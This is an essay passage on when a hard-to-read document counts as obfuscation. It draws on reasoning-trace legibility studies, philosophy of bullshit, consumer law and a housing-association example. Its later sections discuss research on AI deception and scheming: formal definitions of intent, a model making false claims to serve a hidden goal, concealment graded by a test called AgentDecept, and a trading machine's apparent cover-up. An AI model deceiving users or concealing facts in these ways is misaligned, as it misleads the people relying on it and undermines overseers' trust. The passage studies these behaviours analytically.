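Many models now write out long reasoning, called a *trace*, before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on problems from mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school entrance tests. They gave a much weaker model the opening part of a trace, let it continue the reasoning, and recorded whether it got the answer right. They then repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace. A trace scored well if the weak model was often right across these different lengths.

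More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a modest correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but its traces ranked eleventh out of twelve for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the next-highest accuracy among the larger models at 70 percent, ranked first and third for usefulness. A developer therefore can't assume that an accurate model has to be hard to follow.

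As with the Riemann proof, length was a poor guide. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and ranked seventh. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. A short trace may leave out the steps that a weaker reader needs most.

A trace could also score well by stating the answer early, which would help the weak model without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by excluding the parts of traces in which the answer had already appeared, and the rankings stayed broadly similar. But their readers were all language models, and a person might find a 5,716-token trace harder to use than a 686-token one, even if the longer trace contains more of the steps.

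### What a trained model could have produced

To decide whether an easier version was available from a model, we have to say what someone could have changed. A model's answer depends on its prompt, on how much computation it uses, and on its *weights*, the numbers that its training has set. (None of this requires a view on whether a model can intend to be obscure.)

Changing the prompt is usually the cheapest way to get a clearer argument from an AI system. If a user can get a plain explanation by adding "show each step", a company that builds the model into its product could have added the same words. The extra cost may be a fraction of a cent. The evidence is also better than usual, because anyone with access to the model can try the new prompt, whereas nobody can rerun an earnings call with a manager who speaks more plainly. But these trials can prove only that an easier version was available,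 not that none was, because an untried prompt might still work.

Prompting a model for a plainer answer has limits. OpenAI found that models become less able to control the form of their reasoning as they receive more training or think for longer. Someone also has to check that the plainer answer has the same content, since the model may produce a different argument when it tries again.

More computation can help where a new prompt doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning reveals more about what it is doing. This uses more computing power and slightly reduces ability. A translator like Kim and Lee's also needs a second run for each answer. If that run costs two cents and saves a reader ten minutes, it would be within almost any reasonable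 *k*.

Retraining costs far more at the start, but one round can improve every later answer. If a developer spent $1 million on retraining and the model then wrote 100 million answers, the retraining would cost one cent per answer.

Only someone who controls the weights can retrain a model, so the test's outcome may depend on who counts as the sender. A small firm that rents a model may have done all it could with prompts, while the developer could have trained the model to write more clearly. The developer can't just say the weights are fixed, because it chose what to reward during training, much as a credit agency chooses its formula. In 2024, a developer could have cited a large loss of accuracy as a reason not to train for checkable solutions. Kim and Lee's result weakens that excuse, at least for simple mathematics.

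Some answers may have no easier version in words, whatever the prompt or training. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify. A model that has learned to recognise something from millions of examples may be in the same position. Asked why it recognised a face, it could still write a fluent paragraph about the shape of the nose. But if it hadn't recognised the face that way, the paragraph would fail the same-content condition for a reader who wanted the real basis of the answer.

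## Whether the sender must know or intend

Applying the test to a language model's answers doesn't require deciding whether the model can mean to be obscure, because the test only compares how much effort different presentations would take. Ignoring intent seems stranger when the senders are people. People who accuse a company of obfuscating usually mean that it made a document hard to read on purpose, and a company that didn't know an easier version existed would resent the accusation.

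There are at least four ways to treat the sender's state of mind:

- The *basic version* ignores it. A document is obfuscating if an easier version was available.
- The *should-have-known version* adds that a reasonable sender would have known about the easier version.
- The *knowledge version* requires that this particular sender did know about it.
- The *purpose version* requires that the sender chose the harder document in order to hinder the reader.

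### One notice from four managers

Suppose a housing association has to tell 400 tenants why their service charge has gone up. Each tenant is entitled to know how much the association spent on each type of work in their building, this year and last. The association's notice lists 300 invoices by date, so a tenant has to pick out the relevant ones and add them up, which takes about an hour. Its accounting program can produce a one-page table of the totals in 20 minutes, and a tenant can read the table in two minutes. Let *k* be an hour of the manager's time and *r* half an hour of each tenant's.

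Now suppose that four such associations send out identical notices, each for a different reason:

- The strategic manager has already printed the table, which shows that lift repairs have doubled. This manager sends the invoices so that fewer tenants will notice and complain.
- The hurried manager knows how to produce the table but wants to go home 20 minutes earlier.
- The careless manager copies the format of last year's notice without thinking about the readers. The command for the table is in the main menu, where any competent manager would have seen it.
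- The ignorant manager asked the previous manager and the program's supplier whether it could total the invoices by building. Both wrongly said no. Ten minutes of looking through the menus would have turned up the command.

| Manager | Basic | Should have known | Knew | Meant to hinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | obfuscating | obfuscating | obfuscating | obfuscating |
| Hurried | obfuscating | obfuscating | obfuscating | not |
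| Careless | obfuscating | obfuscating | not | not |
| Ignorant | obfuscating | not | not | not |

Under the basic version, the notices all get the same verdict because every manager could have supplied the table within an hour. Under the other versions, identical documents get different verdicts depending on how they came about, which made the danq.me blogger feel hypocritical about minified code.

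Being in a hurry can also change the verdict under the basic version of the test. If the notice was legally due at five o'clock and the manager started it at ten to five, producing the table would have meant missing the deadline, which may be far worse than 20 minutes of extra work. The manager would then be excused for sending the invoices that evening, but not for failing to send the table the next day.

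### Faults in the speaker and faults in the text

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes maxims that people expect one another to follow when they talk. The maxims of manner are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly. The list of invoices is neither brief nor usefully ordered, whichever manager sends it, so a speaker can break these maxims without meaning to.

Intention matters more to what the audience concludes. Grice noted that a speaker who breaks a conversational maxim quietly may mislead people, whereas one who breaks it openly invites them to look for a further meaning. In one of his examples, a reviewer writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home", rather than that she sang it, and readers gather that the singing was dreadful. Under the test, "Miss X sang" is not an easier version of that review,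 because it leaves out the insult. A sender's intention can therefore affect the verdict indirectly, by helping to determine the content.

Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988) defines bullshit by the speaker's attitude. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and hides that indifference. On this account, even a true statement can be bullshit.

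All four managers send figures they know to be accurate, so none is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. A similar attitude, indifference to whether readers understand, would fit the hurried and careless managers. It wouldn't fit the strategic manager, who wants the tenants not to understand, or the ignorant one, who took the trouble to ask. A rule against indifference would also excuse a manager who spent a weekend trying to make the notice clearer but overlooked the command in the main menu, while the should-have-known version would not.

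G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, replied that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. Another kind is a property of the text, so an honest person can believe it and repeat it. Cohen was most interested in academic writing that cannot be made clear without becoming unrecognisable as a version of the original. He called this *unclarifiable unclarity*. One sign of it, which he credited to Arthur Brown, is that adding or removing a "not" leaves the text equally plausible. Tenants would react very differently to "lift repairs have doubled" and "lift repairs have not doubled", so the claim about repairs does not show this sign.

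Cohen's example is a sentence by the philosopher Étienne Balibar about a form of explanation "specifically adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle". Cohen called it a paradigm of bullshit, but added that he knew Balibar was an honest thinker.

Cohen's definition of bullshit and the cheapest-available-presentation test both depend on what other versions of a text are possible. A text is obfuscating under the test if the sender could easily have supplied a clear version, whereas it is bullshit in Cohen's sense if no clear version exists. The invoices are obfuscating but not bullshit, because the table makes them clear. A sentence that cannot be clarified is bullshit but cannot be obfuscating, because no *m′* has the same content.

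An unclarifiable sentence has no definite content for an easier version to keep, so it isn't irreducibly complex in the way that 1,000 random digits are, where changing any digit changes the content. Anyone applying the test therefore has to check first that the document has definite content.

Cohen observes that clarifying a text is often an appropriate answer to the charge that it is bullshit. But if someone defending an obscure author can write a clear paraphrase in five minutes, that is good evidence that the author could have written one too, which supports a charge of obfuscation. A paraphrase that takes a scholar ten years also answers the charge of bullshit, but it does little to show that the author was obfuscating.

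Frankfurt replied, in Prospect's summary, that Cohen had refused to define "clear". The test partly avoids this problem by measuring the effort a particular reader needs. But that effort can be measured only once people agree on what the reader should be able to extract, and in Cohen's cases they disagree about that.

Cohen recommended criticising the product rather than the process behind it, because only the product is visible. He also wanted to avoid accusing innocent people of deliberate obscurity. Both are good reasons to leave motives out of the basic version, though the first applies only in part, because tenants cannot tell from the invoices alone whether a table was available. Someone has to look at the accounting program and find out what the manager knew, but that is usually easier than establishing what the manager wanted.

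### Rules that look at the effect

Under American consumer law, a company can be held to have deceived people without proof that it meant to. In a policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) defined a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. The FTC (2016) restated the standard in much the same terms.

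Under the 1983 statement, the seller's state of mind can make the other elements easier to prove. If a seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need an omitted fact to judge the product, the FTC presumes the fact was material. If a seller intended consumers to read an advertisement in a certain way, the FTC presumes that reading is reasonable. A seller with no such knowledge or intention can still lose on other evidence.

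The FTC also accepts that accurate information may not reach readers. Litton Industries advertised a survey of independent service technicians. The FTC allowed Litton to disclose in fine print that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, because that fact mattered little. But it found fine print inadequate for disclosing that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised.

The policy statement supports dropping intent, but it isn't a precedent for the whole test. The FTC does not have to ask whether the seller could easily have been clearer. If the invoices confused the tenants without giving them any false impression, the notice might not be deceptive.

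California's privacy rules come closer because they compare two designs from the same business. They cover *dark patterns*, website designs that interfere with people's choices. Under the version of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2026) regulations effective from 1 January 2026, the path to a more private option must not be longer or harder than the path to a less private one. For example, a business that lets users agree to the sale of their data in one step must also let them refuse in one step. A business that has already built a short path for one answer can hardly claim that it couldn't build one for the other.

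Under these rules, an interface is a dark pattern if it substantially impairs the user's choice. The business's intent is "not determinative", but it is a factor. If the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix it, the interface is still a dark pattern. The California statute also refers to a "substantial effect". Sheppard Mullin's *California Regulator Cautions Businesses Against the Use of Dark Patterns* reports that the agency stressed effect over intent in an enforcement advisory.

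The regulations are less clear about a business that neither intended the effect nor knew about it. The general definition mentions only the effect, so it seems to cover such a business. But if it does, the separate sentence about knowledge adds very little. In practice, the business may not stay unaware for long, because it must test its methods to make sure they don't undermine people's choices.

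In the housing association example, a rule like this would immediately apply to the strategic and hurried managers. If a tenant wrote to the ignorant manager about the command, that manager would be in the same position as the hurried one when the next notice was due. A written complaint is an easy way to inform a sender, and it leaves a record.

### A definition that requires intention

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites some who exclude anything inadvertent and others with broader accounts. In AI research, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept the requirement in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), but defined intention by how an agent would behave if circumstances changed. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*,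 restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if all of these hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the claim, and it is false;
- S does not believe the claim.

An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. It *intends* an outcome if that outcome was reason enough for its choice, meaning that the agent would have been content to choose something else if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

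Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S either defends or retreats. T sees this action but not S's strength, then decides whether to attack. S earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T earns 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. In the solution they study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

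Suppose that S is weak. Defending earns it 2 points, because T leaves it alone. Retreating would earn only 1, because T would attack. The definition then applies as follows:

- If T were certain not to attack, S could retreat and earn 3 points, so it would no longer want to defend. S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
- T acts as though S were strong, and would have attacked on seeing that S was weak. T therefore has a false belief.
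- S would have defended whether it was strong or weak, so it does not count as believing that it is strong.

Deception and obfuscation can each occur without the other. S deceives T with a signal that takes no effort to read, while a tenant who gives up on the invoices may end up with no belief about lift repairs. The two overlap when a truthful but hard-to-read document leads people to a false conclusion. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, note that Ward's definition covers true statements and omissions as well as lies. They describe a computer-controlled game character that used misdirection, mostly through true statements, in 95.8 percent of its deceptions and made things up in the rest.

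*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the account of intention in ways that matter for the purpose version. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

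The hurried manager is like Bob. Suppose this manager values 20 minutes of free time at 1 point and does not care whether tenants complain. Sending the invoices is worth 1 point and producing the table is worth 0. Those values would be the same if tenants were guaranteed not to complain, so the manager did not intend to keep them quiet. Now suppose the strategic manager, who has already printed the table, values the tenants' silence at 10 points. Sending the invoices is worth 10 and sending the table is worth 0, but if silence were guaranteed, both would be worth 10. This manager therefore sent the invoices to keep the tenants quiet.

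Suppose instead that a manager has not yet made the table and wants both the silence and the free time. The invoices are worth 11 points. If silence were guaranteed, the table would still be worth only 10, so a simple form of the definition would imply that this manager did not intend the silence. Ward and colleagues avoid this by allowing an agent to intend several outcomes together, provided that no smaller group of them would have been reason enough. The table is worth 11 points only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so the manager intended both. Without this refinement, senders could escape the purpose version by pointing to any small convenience they also gained.

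A further refinement limits intention to cases where the agent's choice made a difference. If some tenants were abroad and would not have read either document, the manager did not intentionally keep them quiet.

Ward and colleagues compare an agent's choice with a set of alternatives that it "could have followed instead". Anyone who applies the purpose version therefore still has to decide whether the manager could have sent the table, because a manager who had only the invoices to send cannot have chosen them over the table in order to confuse people.

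Ward and colleagues also mention the legal idea of *indirect intent*, which covers side effects the agent knew were almost certain. A hurried manager who knew that hardly any tenant would add up 300 invoices might indirectly intend to leave tenants uninformed. That description seems fair, but it makes the purpose version much closer to the knowledge version.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) replaces intention with benefit. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby actually or potentially benefits the sender. If tenants stayed quiet because they wrongly concluded from the invoices that costs were steady, even the hurried manager's notice could count as deceptive. But a benefit requirement would exclude senders who only harm themselves, such as the players in the laboratory game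 who broke a 10 into 20 pieces, whereas the basic version includes them.

### Telling the managers apart

A reader can't tell from identical documents which manager sent them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, describe the same problem with language models. A model might wrongly tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because it lacks accurate information, because its training rewarded agreeing with users, or because it is pursuing a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The sentence is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cases differ in which explanation of the output is best supported, so investigators need evidence beyond the output.

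Changing what the sender stands to gain can provide such evidence. If all four managers learned that tenants had lost the right to challenge the charge, the strategic manager would have less reason to withhold the table, but the hurried manager would still want to go home early.

Ward and colleagues tried this kind of experiment on the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the researchers' definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

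The method can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions the first time so that the user would learn to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. An experimenter has to change the sender's incentive without changing anything else that might affect the choice, which is hard to do with a few words of text.

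Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how easily an observer can mistake chance for purpose. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the coins are independent, so nothing in the machine selects the denial for its effect on anyone.

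Shkolnikov proposes comparing errors in both directions. Falsely denying a trade protects the gains from it, whereas falsely admitting to one has no such advantage. If a model favours false statements mainly when they are advantageous, that is evidence that the advantage influences its choice. The same comparison would work for the housing association. A manager who sends invoices after costs rise but a table after they fall looks strategic, whereas one who sends invoices in both cases may just be lazy. Bloomfield's objection that bad news is harder to explain is weak here, because a table can show a rise in as little space as a fall.

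A version of the test that depended on the sender's beliefs might also give different results for the same language model from one prompt to the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can easily alter what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Senders who openly explain their reasons, as Red Hat did when it said it was competing with rivals, are much easier to judge.

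### How knowledge enters the cost

What a sender can supply already depends on what the sender knows, so adding a mental requirement to the test may seem unnecessary. Suppose the accounting program had 300 unlabelled commands and each took two minutes to try. A manager who knew the right command could still produce the table in 20 minutes, but one who didn't would need about five hours, on average, just to find the command. With *k* at one hour, the table would be available only to the manager who knew the command, even though both had the same program.

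In that case, the basic version would also excuse the ignorant manager, by the same reasoning that excused the person who forwarded a gigabyte of pseudorandom data without knowing the seed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI systems that use software tools, also makes no claim about intent but still depends on knowledge. Its graders count silence as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact and the fact was material. They also excuse a model that relied on a corrupted tool result if it had no reason to notice the corruption.

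But a sender who knows how to make an easier version may not know that it is easier. An accountant might have both documents and think the invoices are clearer because they let readers check every item. Under the basic version, the notice would count as obfuscating, since the accountant could have sent the table with no extra effort. Under the knowledge version it should not, since the accountant tried to pick the clearer document. Conversely, when Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he expected that a much shorter proof existed but did not have it. He should also be excused under the knowledge version, because knowing that something easier probably exists is different from knowing how to produce it.

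The sender's purpose makes no difference to the effort involved. The strategic and hurried managers both know how to get the table and could supply it in 20 minutes or less. So the basic version of the test considers the sender's know-how, but not whether the sender realises which document is easier or wants the reader to struggle. Anyone who thinks these things matter has to add them separately.

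### Remedies, blame and ignorance

A critic could accept all this and still object to calling the ignorant manager's notice obfuscating. The manager asked two people who ought to have known, and both gave the wrong answer. In ordinary speech, "obfuscating" is an accusation, and avoidable difficulty alone does not justify one. Ken Adams uses the word for contracts without assuming malice, but most people would take offence if someone used it about them.

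The objection is right about blame, but it does not make the basic version useless. All 1,600 tenants need the table, whichever manager they have, and each association can produce it in 20 minutes. Investigating four managers' motives before asking for it would waste time. If only the purpose version counted, the 1,200 tenants of the other three associations would have no grounds for complaint. Similarly, in California, an agreement that a business obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, so the user gets the choice back without having to prove what the designer wanted.

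Fining or publicly criticising a manager should require at least the should-have-known version of the test, and accusing a manager of hiding something should require the purpose version. Readers should be equally careful about what they infer from a document that is needlessly hard to read. If the four kinds of manager were equally common, a tenant who received the invoices should put the chance that the sender was trying to hide something at only 25 percent.

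Ignorance causes trouble for the other versions too. The knowledge version rewards people for not finding out, because a manager who explores the menus and finds the command must then use it, while one who never looks has no such duty. The should-have-known version removes most of that reward, because a manager gains nothing by avoiding what any competent manager would have learned.

The basic version has a milder form of the same problem, because a sender who stays ignorant would still need a long time to make an easier version. One solution is to spread the time spent learning over all the documents it would improve. If a two-hour course taught a manager to make the table in 20 minutes, a single notice would take two hours and 20 minutes, which is more than *k*. For a manager who sends 12 notices over the period, the course adds only ten minutes to each, and the total of 30 minutes is well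 within *k*. A sender who deliberately avoids learning, for example by telling staff not to look for a simpler format, can be judged by the versions that would otherwise have been available.

Starace and colleagues are stricter with AI developers, holding them responsible for a system's deceptive function even if they did not know about it, and treating a failure to understand the system as making matters worse. This is reasonable when ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, since developers choose how much to test. It would be too strict for obfuscation if the only remedy was a prompt or training method that nobody had yet discovered, just as it would be too strict to blame a mathematician for not having found a shorter proof.
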